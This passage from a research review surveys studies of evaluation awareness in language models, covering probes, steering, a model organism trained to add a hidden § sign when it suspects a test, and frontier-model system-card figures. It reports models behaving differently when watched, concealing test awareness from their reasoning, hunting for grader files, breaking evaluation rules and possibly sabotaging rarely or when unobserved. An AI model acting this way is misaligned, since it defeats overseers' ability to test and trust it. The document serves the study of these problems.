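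Models that classify prompts in words have the same difficulty. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models to tell tests from ordinary use, both in a set of chat transcripts and in Devbunova's four kinds of prompt. They measured *AUROC*, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.644 on the transcripts and 0.491 on Devbunova's prompts. The best model on Devbunova's prompts scored only 0.622.

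### Larger models give other reasons

Larger models may rely less on a prompt's format to recognize a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their answers. Another language model sorted the explanations. In models below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned the format or artificial details such as made-up websites. In the two largest models, this fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons concerned a particular benchmark the model remembered or a particular ability it inferred was being tested.

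The models wrote these reasons when asked, and Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that the reasons may not reflect how the models reached their answers. A larger model may use the same cues as a smaller one but write a more sophisticated explanation. The researchers therefore also estimated how much each *token* (a word or part of a word) contributed to the classification. The most influential 5% of tokens supplied about 70% of the signal in the smaller of two related models and about 45% in the larger one. The larger model therefore relied less on a few tokens, but a classifier that added up many weak stylistic cues would produce the same pattern.

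Singh and Chaudhary then tried to change the classification of 200 prompts that the models had confidently called tests. They edited the prompts to remove cues, steered the activations away from "test", or did both. The averages for the three smaller and three larger models are:

| Method | 1 to 4 billion parameters | 8 to 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the prompt | 54% | 43% |
| Steering | 19% | 35% |
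| Both | 71% | 71% |

When cues were removed from the prompt, the larger models changed their label from "test" to "real use" less often than the smaller ones, as we would expect if they relied less on surface features. These figures don't measure whether a model that changed its label would then answer a dangerous request differently.

It is also unclear how much evaluation awareness grows with model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used probes on 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters and concluded that it grows predictably. Nayan and colleagues, who asked the models directly, found that AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in size. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17. Devbunova's results raise the possibility that probes partly measure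 how clearly larger models represent layout.

### Recognition without words

A model can represent that it is being tested without saying so, or say so and still act the same way. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) calls for distinguishing between recognition, words and actions. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared activations with what the models said in six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters.

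Each probe was built from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presented it as a real user's request and the other as an evaluation. This avoids training the probe on benchmark layout. At the best layer of every model, the probe separated questions in an honesty benchmark from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7, though the benchmark questions and the conversations still differed in topic, style and length.

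To measure signs of test awareness in the models' words, Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score 3,000 answers from each model on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation to the test). In every model, at least 93.9% of the answers scored 0. The probe hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. The correlation between its readings and the scores stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models the probe did no better than a random direction.

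The correlation could not have been very high, because so few answers mentioned a test. If a model mentions a test in 5% of its answers, even a probe that ranked all of those answers above the rest would reach a correlation of only about 0.38. The comparison with random directions is therefore more informative than the correlation of 0.19.

Steering towards "evaluation" did change what the models wrote. At the most effective setting, the average score rose by about 0.2 in one model, 0.7 in another and 1.5 in a third. A fourth gave erratic results and often returned empty answers. So steering along the direction can make a model talk about tests, even though the direction's ordinary level barely predicts when the model will do so. This is possibly because the steering was much stronger than any normal cue. At full strength, the researchers added a vector as long as the model's average activation.

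Nayan and colleagues looked for links between more of these measures by running eight experiments on up to 37 open models and calculating 15 correlations between the results. The only significant correlation was between how well a model detects tests and how it responds when someone reframes a harmful request. They conclude that evaluation awareness is several loosely related capabilities. Noisy measurements can also produce weak correlations, so the capabilities may be more closely related than they appear. Still, an evaluator who has measured one can't assume that she knows the others.

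#### A model trained to give a silent signal

To detect unspoken awareness of a test, researchers need examples in which they know that the model recognised one. To create such examples, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a *model organism*, which is a model deliberately given a trait so that researchers can study it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was in an evaluation, and to mention neither the sign nor the evaluation in its written reasoning.

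| Prompts | Not told either way | Told it is in an evaluation | Told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge benchmark | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests from a safety benchmark | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Real conversations | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

In the last two columns, a statement about evaluation can switch the sign on or off for the same questions, so the sign depends on more than layout. Without such a statement, however, the model marked real conversations more often than harmful requests from a safety benchmark. Across 16 sets of prompts, the sign tended to appear where the original model's output had described something as looking like a test question. It did not follow comments in that output about the intention behind a request. This resembles Volkswagen's software, which also detected tests by their outward features.

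The training may have produced this pattern. Donnelly and colleagues kept examples from benchmarks only if the model had already used the sign, and examples from real conversations only if it had not. This removed the tests that the model overlooked, so it learned what to mark from the obvious ones. The original model had mentioned an evaluator's intention in 14% of its answers to the harmful requests in the table. We can't conclude that ordinary models recognise only the outward features of a test.

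Donnelly and colleagues next tried to predict the sign from the model's activations. Across four sets of prompts, the best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661. A method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.717, and one that uses a second model to describe them reached 0.632. On one of the four sets, no method clearly beat chance. The researchers built these tools on the original model to keep the tools from learning what the sign meant, but the later training may have changed the activations they were built to detect.

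Other researchers have studied models trained to add type hints, which are optional notes about data types, to Python code when they are being tested. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* reports that such models put nearly all their awareness of being tested into words, unless they had to answer without reasoning first. Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, resampled the reasoning of two models until it no longer mentioned a test. Both models still used type hints more in tests than in ordinary use, by 7.0% and 65.3%. These results are compatible, because a model may usually mention a test when it recognises one and still behave differently when its reasoning doesn't mention it.

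### Figures for frontier models

In February 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, one of the outside evaluators that contributed to it, received early versions of the model on 24 and 26 January. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model talked about evaluation so much that Apollo doubted the tests could reveal a lot. Apollo expected better experiments to take a long time and declined to give a formal assessment. It also said that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

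The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested the same model over three working days and compared it with two earlier ones:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions an evaluation without being asked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognises a single test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

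An evaluator who counted only mentions of evaluation would have concluded that awareness had fallen sharply, even though the other two measures rose. The rate of mentions also depends heavily on the test. Apollo saw frequent mentions in a model that mentioned evaluation in only 2.3% of UK AISI's interactions.

The 45.5% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistakes real conversations for tests. A model that called everything a test would score 100%. Having the model choose which of two conversations is the test avoids this problem, because guessing scores 50% on average.

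*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for sabotage of safety research, in which a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory. UK AISI found no sabotage by Opus 4.6, but it warned that the model might commit sabotage very rarely or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it. More runs help only with the first possibility. If 300 independent runs contain no sabotage, a true rate above 1% is unlikely, but only in situations that the model treats like the test. Similarly, more laboratory tests would not have exposed the Volkswagen cars that turned on their full emissions controls only when they detected a test.

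Later models have not followed a simple trend. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 mentions "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 put its awareness into words significantly more often than earlier models. The same month, it reported that Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading, which the model did not always express. To get more information from a model's words, Aranguri's *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* estimates how likely the model is to mention a test even when it doesn't.

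#### Making tests more like ordinary use

Realistic details may not keep a model from suspecting a test if the task makes little sense. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models in simulated workplaces and concluded that awareness depends on how plausible the task is, rather than on how realistic the setting looks. This fits Anthropic's observations of Opus 4.6, which sometimes suspected a test when it had to use an empty database or prove a false theorem.

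Real requests avoid both problems. Anthropic reran 9,000 past coding requests from its employees with Opus 4.6 and found no sabotage. But ordinary coding requests may seldom give a model a reason to commit sabotage, so the result is weak evidence of what it would do if it had one.

### Reasoning about the grader

Some models reason about how someone will judge them. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo, describes models that search for files such as "grader.py" during tests and discuss what the grader wants. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents which broke the rules of a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked, rather than in stealing the answers.

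Working out what earns a good score goes beyond recognising a test. However, the grader is often a program, and a model that reads the program's code can use this leaked information to maximise its score without any idea of what the evaluator hoped to learn. To show that the model understands the evaluator's aim, an experimenter would have to remove the code and see whether the model can still work out which behaviour she is measuring.

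A model can also misjudge the evaluator's purpose. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, a 2026 paper, examines the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B on a set of safety tests. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of its abilities may therefore look less safe than one that doesn't think about tests at all. The paper recommends that evaluators report how often each interpretation occurs instead of a single rate of awareness.

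### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Researchers disagree about how much a system's awareness of being tested distorts safety results. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* cites work by Fan and others that links mentions of a test with more refusals and inflated safety scores. Hobbhahn reports that removing awareness increases covert misbehaviour and that adding awareness reduces it. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and others in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%. It adds that the existing studies used only English.

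Mentions of a test can correlate with refusals even if awareness of the test has no effect. Suppose a model receives 100 blatantly dangerous requests and 100 subtle ones. It refuses 90% of the blatant requests and 40% of the subtle ones, whether or not it suspects a test. It mentions a test in 50% of its answers to the blatant requests and 10% of its answers to the subtle ones, because blatant requests look more like tests. Of the 60 answers that mention a test, 49 are refusals, or 82%. Of the other 140, 81 are refusals, or 58%. The 24-point gap arises only because most of the answers that mention a test are responses to blatant requests, which the model refuses more often anyway.

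One way to avoid this mistake is to keep the request the same and change only what the model is told about the situation. Nayan and colleagues did this with 200 harmful requests and 35 models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. If the models were cautious only because they expected a test, telling them that the situation was real should have raised compliance. Both statements may have made the request seem more serious.

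The researchers tested four changes of wording on each of the 35 models, and 21 of the 140 effects were significant. The other 119 were too small to detect, but not necessarily zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 18% to 13% in a single model with a two-sided 5% test, an experimenter would need about 820 independent requests under each wording, though using the same requests for both can reduce that number. The effects were large in a few models. For example, describing the situation as hypothetical raised the compliance of one 7-billion-parameter model by 30 points.

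Anthropic used steering to suppress Opus 4.6's internal representation of being tested. According to the system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, and other results changed little. A second explanation in the card is that the model recognises misuse partly by wondering whether it is being tested. If so, it would also do this in ordinary use, and steering would have removed a real safeguard. Thezvi notes that the steering reduced mentions of tests more than unspoken awareness of them, so the experiment may underestimate the effect of removing that awareness entirely.

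A model could also behave better because it expects someone to review its actions, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) included this possibility in its tests of 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. It independently varied 12 features of each scenario, including whether humans would review the AI's actions, and collected more than 600,000 responses. The features with the largest effects were whether the AI had a goal, whether its goals conflicted with those of humans, and whether it was told to avoid misconduct or to act independently. Human review was not among them. The six features that would matter to a strategic agent, including review, explained misconduct about as well as the other six.

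The study also addresses a mistake that can affect any test that removes a cue. Suppose an evaluator tells a model that she may replace it, sees no misconduct, and rewrites the scenario until the model misbehaves in 20 runs out of 100. She then removes the threat of replacement, and misconduct falls. Because she chose wording that happened to work with the threat present, removing some other detail might have reduced misconduct just as much, so the fall doesn't show that the threat caused the misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against this by tuning their scenarios on random combinations of features. An evaluator who tunes a scenario and then removes the signs of a test needs the same safeguard.

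### What skill at games tells an evaluator

Winning strategic games is weak evidence that a model can infer the purpose of a safety test. The model may have won by counting its opponents' past moves, a method that would take many rounds with an evaluator, and a safety test may give it only one. Or it may have won by playing an equilibrium strategy, which it can do without modeling its opponents. Winning is also no evidence that a model able to infer a test's purpose would use that ability to mislead someone.

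Accurate predictions of people are somewhat more relevant, because evaluators are people. A model trained on published tests may have learned how evaluators write and which situations they tend to construct. It could then recognise a new test from these patterns without representing what this evaluator wants to learn, just as Maia predicts a stranger's chess moves from other people's games.

Poor results in games also don't rule out that a model can detect a safety test, because it can notice a benchmark's layout without tracking anyone's beliefs. GPT-5.4 did worse than a constant guess at reporting its opponent's beliefs in the hide-and-seek experiments, but it might still recognize a test. Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests, though it could not have played matching pennies.

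An evaluator who suspects that a model is behaving well for her benefit has to test for that directly. Her report should state these controls:

| Control | What to report |
|---|---|
| Format | Results for the same requests as benchmark questions and as ordinary conversation |
| New sources | How well a probe works on benchmarks and conversations absent from its training |
| Purpose | Results when the signs of a test stay the same but the evaluator's apparent aim changes |
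| False alarms | How often the model mistakes real conversations for tests |
| Unspoken awareness | How often the model mentions a test, and separately how often it recognises one when asked |
| Interventions | The effect of steering along a random direction, or of adding an equally serious statement that is not about testing |
| Behaviour | Changes in what the model does, as well as in whether it calls something a test |
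| Scenario design | How many versions the evaluator tried, and which features were present while she tuned them |

With these controls, an evaluator can make a narrow claim that others can check. For example, she might report that a model answered 60% of 1,000 borderline questions in real conversations and 58% of 1,000 similar questions in tests, and that the test rate hardly changed when her apparent aim did. Chance could produce a difference of about four points in samples of that size. Her results would make it unlikely that testing greatly affects how often the model answers these questions, but they could not rule out an effect of two or three points.
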